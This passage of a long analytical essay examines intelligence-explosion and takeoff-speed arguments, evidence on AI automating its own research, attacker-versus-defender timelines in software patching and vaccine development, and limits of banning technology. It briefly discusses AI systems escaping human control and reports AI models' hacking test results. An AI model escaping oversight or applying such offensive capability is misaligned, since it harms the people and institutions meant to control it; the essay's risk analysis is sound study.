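2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

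Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". The first machine might design a successor twice as good, which designs one 50% better, which designs one 25% better, with each gain half the last. Every machine would then design a better one, but none would ever be more than 4.8 times as good as the first. Or each successor might be twice as good but take twice as long to design, in which case ability would grow by the same amount every year instead of exploding. Good's conclusion depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they follow one another, but his famous passage makes no claim about either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something else it needs.

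Quotations often omit the proviso about docility. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for instance, the passage ends with a full stop just before it. Without the proviso, Good seems more relaxed than he was, though he did open the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought the machines could give useful political and economic advice, and would need to, because their existence would cause new problems. In von Neumann's terms, he hoped the machines would speed up society's response as well as the inventions. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good later changed his mind, and in 1998 he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence.

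Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that error is weak evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed.

Von Neumann had come close to Good's third step. In lectures on automata from the late 1940s, not published as a book until 1966, he argued that a machine above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complicated than itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list that book beside Good's papers among earlier discussions of machine intelligence and its consequences. But von Neumann did not use the idea in the Fortune essay, where people do all the inventing.

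### Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a place for Good's missing quantities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At first, all the effort comes from people. Once the system can do much of the work itself, its improvements add to the effort, and Good's loop begins.

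What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes. For example, suppose the system does all the research on itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence *I*, and that *I* starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit a year.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth | Years to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Hyperbolic | 1 |
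| Stays the same | Exponential | 7 |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | Quadratic | 61 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Linear | 999 |

All four cases have the same loop and begin at the same speed, so someone watching the first few weeks could hardly tell them apart. Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so nobody can put real numbers into the equation, but it is useful for showing where people disagree.

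Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low, partly because there might be an overhang, a stock of something useful that already exists when the key discovery comes. If the world already has far more computers than the first human-level program needs, the program's owners can run thousands of copies the next day. A reader discussing the same chapter found this case weak, because an overhang is a one-off gain and people had probably used up much of it already. The reader thought the argument for a fast takeoff had to rest on an enormous increase in effort.

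Bostrom classed takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. He chose these ranges with people's ability to respond in mind. Over decades, governments can try a policy, see it fail and write another. Over months, they have to improvise with the institutions they have. Over a few hours, only arrangements made beforehand can matter. The responses in this history fit this scale fairly well. American states took decades to pass workmen's compensation laws, which is as long as a slow takeoff. The SEC could have introduced its trading pauses during a moderate one. A fast one would leave time for little more than what the passengers of Flight 93 did.

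### Gradual growth can still be fast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a single project could get far ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might improve itself from obscurity to dominance in days or weeks. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small improvements made in different places. Firms buy from one another, copy each other's work and hire each other's staff, so a leader seldom gets far ahead, and he expected AI to raise growth across the whole economy.

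Hanson's economy-wide growth would still be fast. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every 900 or 1,000 years among farmers, and has doubled about every 15 years since industry took over. Each change sped up growth by a factor of roughly 60 to 250. A similar speedup would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Even at three months, the world economy would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, in the 32 months the European Union spent agreeing on the text of its AI Act.

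Two earlier changes are weak evidence for predicting a third. Still, the example separates the spread of power from the speed of change, which the word "gradual" tends to confuse. If Hanson is right, power stays spread among many firms and countries, and those who must respond have much the same tools as those who cause the danger, but they do not have more time.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, suggests calling a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and even this "slow" takeoff would bring faster world economic growth than any in recorded history.

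*Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is likely because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. People will therefore be living with the effects of weaker systems before the most powerful ones arrive. On this view, someone who expects a slow takeoff should expect large changes sooner than someone who expects a sudden leap at the end.

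The disagreement is over whether a slightly worse machine always has slightly smaller effects. A nuclear reactor is a counterexample. If each fission causes 0.99 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, and if each causes 1.01, it grows, although the two piles of uranium are nearly identical. Yudkowsky has long argued that intelligence may have such thresholds, since human brains are not very different from those of other apes, yet only humans went to the moon. He answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*. Christiano's argument works well where usefulness rises smoothly with ability, as it mostly has for chatbots and coding tools. It is weaker for a research loop, because a small difference in ability could determine whether the loop sustains itself.

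Even a gradual takeoff may be too fast for the institutions that have to deal with it. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. In his review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope but is still dangerous to ski.

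Christiano's concern has become more urgent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it. This is compatible with his essay, which uses "slow takeoff" to describe the shape of the curve without claiming that such a takeoff would be safe.

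### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the British philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine what a decade of very fast progress would mean for decisions. They ask readers to imagine every scientific and technological development they would expect by 2125, if progress continued at the pace of the last century, arriving within ten years. They think this is likely, and that the acceleration may begin before 2030.

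The paper's claim requires only that AI can do the work of human researchers, not that there is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. According to the forum post that introduced the paper, the result holds even if AI never improves itself, companies soon stop adding computing power, and software advances more slowly than before. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, estimates that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold every year. At that rate, AI research effort would go from a hundredth of all human research effort to a hundred times as much in about three years.

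If research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth steady, as Bloom and his co-authors found, a century of progress at today's pace would end with about 200 times as much effort as it began with. Making the same progress in a decade would take ten times as much effort at each stage, or about 2,000 times today's level by the end. If AI systems can replace researchers one for one, a twentyfold yearly increase in their research effort would reach that level in under three years. This is well within the decade, so moderate errors in any of these numbers would make little difference.

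Work that thinking can't speed up is a bigger constraint. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them in clinical trials, and AI makes everything except the trials instantaneous. The drug still takes six years, so development is only 1.7 times as fast. For research to run ten times faster, the parts that can't be sped up must take no more than a tenth of the original time. This is easy to believe of mathematics and software, but much harder of medicine, power stations or anything else that people have to build and test. A century of progress in some fields and fifteen years of it in others seems more plausible than a century of progress in all of them.

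MacAskill and Moorhouse call the mismatch between what speeds up and what does not *asymmetric acceleration*. This is the idea in their paper closest to von Neumann's argument. If progress runs ten times faster and a treaty still takes five years to negotiate, fifty years of change at the old pace will happen during the negotiation. The same calculation works for real responses from the past.

| Response | Time it took | Old-pace change in that time, at double speed | At ten times the speed |
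|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules on trading pauses | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Agreement on the text of the EU's AI Act | 32 months | 5 years | 27 years |
| A five-year treaty negotiation | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| American workmen's compensation laws | 45 years | 90 years | 450 years |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates how fifty, or even thirty, years of technological progress would affect a negotiation. The United States proposed a draft in August 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, it would have reached the level of 1994 by the time diplomats signed. Microprocessors, genetic engineering and the web would all have arrived during the talks, and the delegations would have had to decide repeatedly whether the text still covered the danger.

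The five years are an assumption, though, and the speed of political response can vary here, as it did with share trading and hijackings. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But after eight years of failed talks, they already knew which issues were in dispute and had a good idea of what each side would accept. A government facing a danger that appeared last month has no such preparation.

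The paper's abstract mentions new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Only the first resembles what von Neumann feared. The others call for decisions more than for countermeasures against attack. As with his weapons, a hurried choice may be hard to reverse, and society may have to make several at once.

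### What it takes for the loop to sustain itself

AI already helps to improve AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to a spreadsheet that replaces paper. Computers have helped engineers to design better computers since the 1950s without setting off an explosion, so a loop leads to one only if it is strong enough.

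Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which ability would reach infinity at a finite date. Better AI increases research effort, more effort produces better algorithms (methods that reach the same result with less computing), and better algorithms produce better AI. This loop accelerates progress on its own if the strengths of its three links multiply to more than one.

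They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms each grew about threefold a year in recent years. So to keep progress from slowing, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. According to the data they use, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

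To see how close the world is, they used a survey in which Anthropic's own staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over that period, so productivity rose about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, short of the 100% needed. On these figures, the loop amplifies progress but would gradually slow if companies stopped hiring and buying chips.

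This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a doubling of productivity over the same 16 points would raise research effort by only about 22% for each doubling of efficiency. But they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms as a whole have been improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the loop would sustain itself if effort rose by just 39% per doubling, and the fourfold figure implies a larger rise than that. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself depends on the productivity gain and the rate of algorithmic improvement, neither of which anyone outside the companies can check well. Cunningham and colleagues stress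 that the data are poor, and they think the loop is getting stronger.

Several things could weaken it again. Research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share measures how much researchers contribute, and the number of chips stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by only ten, the cube root of a thousand. AI may also improve some parts of the process and not others. If half of the computing in a training run goes on a step that AI can't improve, perfecting the other half can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stops once AI has made the improvements it can.

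Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the loop is more likely to sustain itself. They argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year, and that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a slower loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more research.

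The time each trip around the loop takes also limits growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. Training a large model still takes weeks or months. If each new generation takes at least a month, ability might double in the first month, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third, which is much faster than exponential growth but still finite on every date. Ord thinks that economists' models have made infinite growth look easier to reach than it is. This matters little for von Neumann's argument, because a parliament can't keep up with growth this fast even if it stays finite.

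People also still have some power to delay the technology, because the machines that may come to do the inventing run, for now, in data centres that need planning permission. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition helped to cancel at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. As with the reactor at Columbia University, a slow and quarrelsome political process was able to delay a technology.

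### What AI companies report and what others have found

Most of the direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from the companies that sell it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI systems had led 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The company also reported that it had not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

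The two findings are more compatible than they may seem, because a large rise in what AI does can go with a modest change in how fast the company moves. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work in no time, or speed up the rest considerably. This is only a rough guide, since 26% of the work may not have taken 26% of the time.

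OpenAI's claims are harder to reconcile. It reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Yet it estimated in October that its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take people two to eight hours. Both statements can be true if the company runs each long task many times and keeps the attempts that work. In July it reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI agents writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the agents, since the same chips could run experiments, but it doesn't measure what the agents accomplished.

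Self-reports by people who use these tools have been wrong before. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026, but the trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports. Nobody has published a comparable trial of AI research inside a leading company.

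In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems but also have reasons to think highly of their own work, so the split doesn't show who is right. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at coding and research increasingly for internal use. If they do, legislators will learn what AI can do later than if the systems were released publicly, and this delay will add to the time they spend debating a response.

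On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and more than twenty others published a joint paper warning about the automation of AI research, which GovAI summarises in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). The group argues that a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and that years of progress might then take months or less.

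They share von Neumann's worry that society will respond too slowly, but they apply it to biological and computer threats rather than nuclear weapons. The Russian newspaper site MK.ru (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports their concern that powerful systems could produce such threats faster than the measures needed to counter them. They ask governments to place auditors inside the companies and to prepare ways of restraining the process before it starts, because, as they put it in a phrase Olson (2026) used for an Axios headline, the "window for action may close".

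The paper's warning deserves attention because people who compete with one another signed it, including some whose employers would profit from the technology. The paper is weaker as evidence that an explosion is coming, because its figures on automation come from the companies themselves and its authors call the effects uncertain. They accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process. Two weeks earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated the loop's current strength. Their work does not contradict the paper, because Chan and his co-authors are concerned with what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research.

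Governments may not be able to tell when AI self-improvement begins to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the process like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next when the number is above one and fade when it is below one. The number can pass one before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below one.

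Suppose a first improvement is worth one unit, each four-month cycle after it yields 0.9 times as much as the last, and the gains add up. After a year, the total is 3.4 units. If each cycle instead yields 1.1 times as much as the last, the total after a year is 4.6, and present measures of AI ability might easily miss the difference. After ten years, the totals are 9.6 and 182. A legislature that waited for the two curves to separate before it began to write a law would still have its 32 months, or its five years, ahead of it.

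## Whether defences speed up too

In the rough model of unanswered threats, society falls further behind only if response times shrink more slowly than the intervals between new threats. Software security and vaccine development are good fields for checking whether this has happened, because people in both publish dates for threats and countermeasures.

### How soon attackers use a software flaw

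A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The program's maker fixes it with a patch, which users then have to install. The best-known series on attackers' speed comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The series gives the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack, with a negative number if the attack came first. The table combines the latest estimate, from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), with values from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, Information Security Buzz and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

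| Period | Average time from patch to first known attack (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The average can fall without any attacker working faster, because it includes *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, and their share can rise. If attackers used zero-days 20 days before the patch on average and other flaws 60 days after it, a rise in the share of zero-days from 62% to 70% would cut the overall average from about 10 days to 4. Zero-days did rise from 62% of Mandiant's cases in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023 (97 of the 138 flaws it studied), according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024).

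Attackers also seem to be exploiting flaws that already have patches faster than before. In 2023 they exploited 12% of these within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, while in earlier years at least a quarter had gone unused for more than six months. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, the source of these figures, says that some of the dates are estimates and that companies may simply have become better at noticing early attacks. Attacks before a patch are not new. In 2012 the researchers Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found eighteen flaws that attackers had been using for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed them.

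Mandiant sells help to companies under attack, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and it sees only some of the attacks. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. The Zero Day Clock, a website by the security chief of the software company Sysdig, puts the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 771 days for 2018, twelve times Mandiant's average, and 84 days for 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site does not clearly define an exploit, and that almost nobody was keeping lists of exploited flaws in 2018.

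The missing lists matter because people filled them in later. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, opened its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack in November 2021, with 287 entries on the first day. A flaw that attackers first used in January 2018 could not enter the catalogue until then, so they appear to have waited almost four years. Recent flaws produce the opposite error, because a 2026 study of flaws from 2025 cannot include any that attackers will first use in 2028. Together, the two errors make past attacks look slower and recent ones faster than they were. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) removed the years that late entries had distorted and still found that attackers now begin within days, but only for the minority of flaws that they exploit at all.

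In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used public records to try to date both the attack and the patch for 3,758 exploited flaws. They found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. Most of the attack dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and in their first attempt, 40% of the dates recorded the publication of attack code rather than its use. They excluded bulk listings and pairs of dates they could not put in order, which left 366 flaws. The first dated record of a patch is older than the first record of an attack for 307 of these, by a median of about six months, and newer for the other 59, by a median of about eight days. These figures don't show whether the patch or the attack came first, because either can be recorded well after it happened. Many of the 307 flaws were catalogued long after the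 patch, and attackers may have been using them for years by then.

### How soon organisations patch

The American telecoms company Verizon studies patching every year with data from security firms. Its 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws in CISA's catalogue, the ones that most need a quick response. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The median number that an organisation had to patch in a year rose from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

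For a typical organisation, these figures show the interval between new flaws falling from about 33 days to 23, while the response time rose by a third, from 32 days to 43. The average number of such flaws open at any moment therefore rose from about one (11 × 32/365) to nearly two (16 × 43/365). This widening gap fits von Neumann's argument. The true numbers are probably higher, because a few very long delays raise the average response time above the median.

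*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes four years of data that the security firm Qualys supplied to Verizon. Organisations patched faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024. They slowed down in 2025, though one slower year does not establish a trend. That year, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. A case is one flaw on one machine or system, and the total number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

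Abbasi takes this as evidence that patching by hand has hit a fixed limit, which Verizon suggested calling the "speed of light", but his own figures don't quite support that. The number of cases still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, but their share of all cases fell from about 45% to 35%. The number closed within four weeks grew roughly ninefold, while the total grew less than eightfold. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so the idea that people can't go any faster suits its business. Part of the growth in cases may also come from Qualys gaining customers and CISA lengthening its list.

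The delay can be much longer when a patch has to pass through several organisations. Android phones run on a version of Linux, whose developers publish their fixes openly. *Aftershock* (2026) traced fixes for flaws that its researchers could exploit and found that they took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Google's own Pixel phones. Nearly all of the delay came after Google had added the fix to the shared Android code. During that time, an attacker could read the fix and work out the flaw in phones that still lacked it.

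Some of this slowness is sensible. An update may conflict with other software, and a careless one can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A hospital cannot restart a scanner while a patient is inside. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to work out which of their checks prevent such accidents and which are kept only out of bureaucratic habit.

### AI on both sides

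AI explains little of the record of break-ins up to 2025. CPO Magazine notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the strongest models appeared. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how quickly this could change. In spring 2025 no model could solve its expert-level hacking exercises. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, solved 73% of them. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 and captured the whole network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show how often an attack on an alert company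 would succeed.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to a dozen large organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The extra discoveries apparently did not overwhelm the engineers who write the patches at these firms, although many people had expected them to.

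The effect on attackers is less clear. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws, which does not in itself make customers safer. The extra discoveries may still help later, because attackers with similar tools would eventually have found some of the same flaws. Mosk also notes that the public record shows when a company issued a patch but not when its users installed it. The firms are among the richest in the industry, and a small company might have coped less well.

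Freelance researchers, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, had no access to the model. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software found 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The programme helped some firms it did not include, because these researchers moved to software where they could still find flaws.

Even if both sides use AI equally well, slow installation can widen the gap, as slow political agreement did in the model of a fast takeoff. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to exploit a newly published flaw, while the defender needs five days to write a patch and thirty to install it, leaving the system exposed for 25 days. If AI speeds up exploiting the flaw and writing the patch tenfold, but not installation, the attacker needs one day and the defender 30.5, so the exposure grows to 29.5 days. *Organizational Security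 Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites research with a similar result: breaches became more frequent although attackers and defenders had adopted AI to the same degree.

### From a genome to a vaccine

The defenders' gain is much easier to see in vaccine development. Before 2020, the mumps vaccine was the usual example of fast development, taking about four years from the collection of the virus in 1963 to the American licence in 1967. The measles vaccine took nine years. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. China and Russia had approved vaccines earlier, the first for the Chinese army, but large trials had not yet shown that they worked.

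Moderna's vaccine got its American authorisation sixteen days after the British decision, and its dates show where the time went.

| Step | Finished in 2020 | Days it took |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for trials | 7 February | 25 |
| Checks before the first injection | 16 March | 38 |
| Early trials, for safety and dose | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 16 November | 112 |
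| More data and official review | 18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took only two of the 342 days, so even instant design would have saved little time. Trials in people took 72% of the total. AI could save more time by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, but trials would still have to wait for the volunteers' bodies to respond.

The early steps of vaccine development had been getting faster for years. Barney Graham and two colleagues at the American National Institutes of Health found that the time from choosing a genetic sequence to the first injection in a volunteer was 20 months for SARS in 2003, 4 months for swine flu in 2009 and a little over 3 months for Zika in 2016. Moderna needed just over 2 months for Covid-19. It could move that fast because years of preparation, not counted in the 326 days, had already taught researchers how to hold the virus's spike protein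 in the right shape for a vaccine, through work on the related disease MERS.

The large trials are hard to speed up because they depend on volunteers catching the disease. Half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo, and the researchers wait until there are enough infections to compare the groups. If 15,000 people get the placebo and 0.1% of them fall ill each week, there are 15 cases a week, and 150 cases take ten weeks. If the disease is ten times rarer, the same trial takes almost two years. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill by the final count, a reduction of 95%. The companies got their answer quickly in part because so many people were catching the disease.

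Governments and companies also saved time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. They paid for factories and millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They risked having to throw everything away, but this removed most of the wait for manufacture at the start. Most of the world still had to wait. By the end of 2021 more than half of all people had received a dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had, so the response time for most people there was two years or more, rather than 326 days.

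Vaccines and patches are thus delayed at similar stages. People can now design either one quickly, and most of the remaining time goes on checking that it is safe and getting it to everybody who needs it. Testing can be shortened more for patches than for vaccines. A company can try a patch on copies of its systems overnight, but a vaccine trial has to wait for participants' immune systems to respond to each dose.

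COVID-19 may also have been an unusually easy target. When scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in 1983–84, the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no effective vaccine. The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development shows what is possible when the science is already in place. It is little evidence of how quickly a vaccine could be developed for a pathogen designed to make that difficult.

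### The 100 Days Mission

In June 2021 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, backed a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The plan has similar goals for tests and treatments. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, had proposed the vaccine target.

Moderna's human trials alone took 245 days, so to meet the target, developers have to do much of the work before the disease appears. They would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each family of dangerous viruses, and agree in advance on trial plans and factories. When a new member of the family emerged, they would change the part that matches the virus and run a shorter trial, because they would already know a good deal about the rest of the vaccine.

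No vaccine against a newly discovered disease has yet met the target, but outbreaks of known diseases have shown that preparation helps responders start quickly. In Uganda, health workers began vaccinating contacts of Ebola patients on 3 February 2025, four days after the government declared the outbreak. The virus was the Sudan type, which had no licensed vaccine, but researchers had a candidate and a trial plan ready. The outbreak ended after about a dozen confirmed cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

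Political support for vaccine development is uneven. In August 2025 the American health department wound down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech had made. Responses can slow again if governments stop funding the preparation that made them faster.

### The time before a capability spreads

People need some warning to prepare, and the way AI spreads may provide it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, a few companies might have a model that can break into a power grid's computers, and everybody else knows that criminals will soon have one too.

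The buffer exists because the best models are extremely expensive to train, and it ends as matching them gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing centre can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She therefore thinks that governments cannot keep a given level of AI capability out of terrorists' hands for good, and should use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea that she extends, urging work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

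According to Toner, there are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of models that anyone can download, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that work on countermeasures starts sooner. She is pessimistic about society's chances of coping if several new dangers arrive within a few years. She is also less confident that the approach would help against an AI system that escapes human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

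The length of the buffer depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they were about three months behind on average in general ability. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier at hacking. If that lag also applies to Mythos Preview, its abilities should have become widely available between August and November 2026.

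It may take longer in this case, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. ExploitBench, a test used by the American government's AI evaluation centre, measures how many attack goals a model can achieve against flawed software. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while GLM-5.2, which came out ten weeks later, scored 21.4.

A buffer of four to seven months is enough for some responses. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch can install several rounds of fixes in that time, if someone has found the flaws. The Pixel phones' 181 days would use up nearly all of it. A vaccine developed at the pace of 2020 would come months too late, and one developed in 100 days would still have to reach several billion people.

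Faster AI progress could also shorten the buffer, the time open-weight models take to match today's best model. If they trail it by 7 points on Epoch AI's index, they would match it in six months at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or in three months at twice that pace. But a fix that now takes 181 days to reach a phone would still take that long unless the people who deliver it changed how they work.

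## Banning, slowing or steering technology

Von Neumann gave three reasons for calling a ban on particular technologies a "pseudosolution" to the problem of new dangers arriving faster than people can respond to them.

Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He argued that any attempt to sort a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within ten years, so in the long run only stopping all technological progress would work. His evidence was military secrecy, which in his experience lasted perhaps five years.

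Von Neumann also thought a ban would need worldwide enforcement. Because the harmful uses are so close to the useful ones and have military value, a country that cheats gains an advantage over those that comply. But an authority able to stop cheating everywhere could exist only after nations had settled the disputes that made the ban necessary.

Von Neumann's main objection to banning technology was that prohibition is contrary to "the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine people accepting a ban only if the feared disasters had already happened and destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. Two world wars had not done that, and he noted that industry had recovered quickly even in the worst-hit areas.

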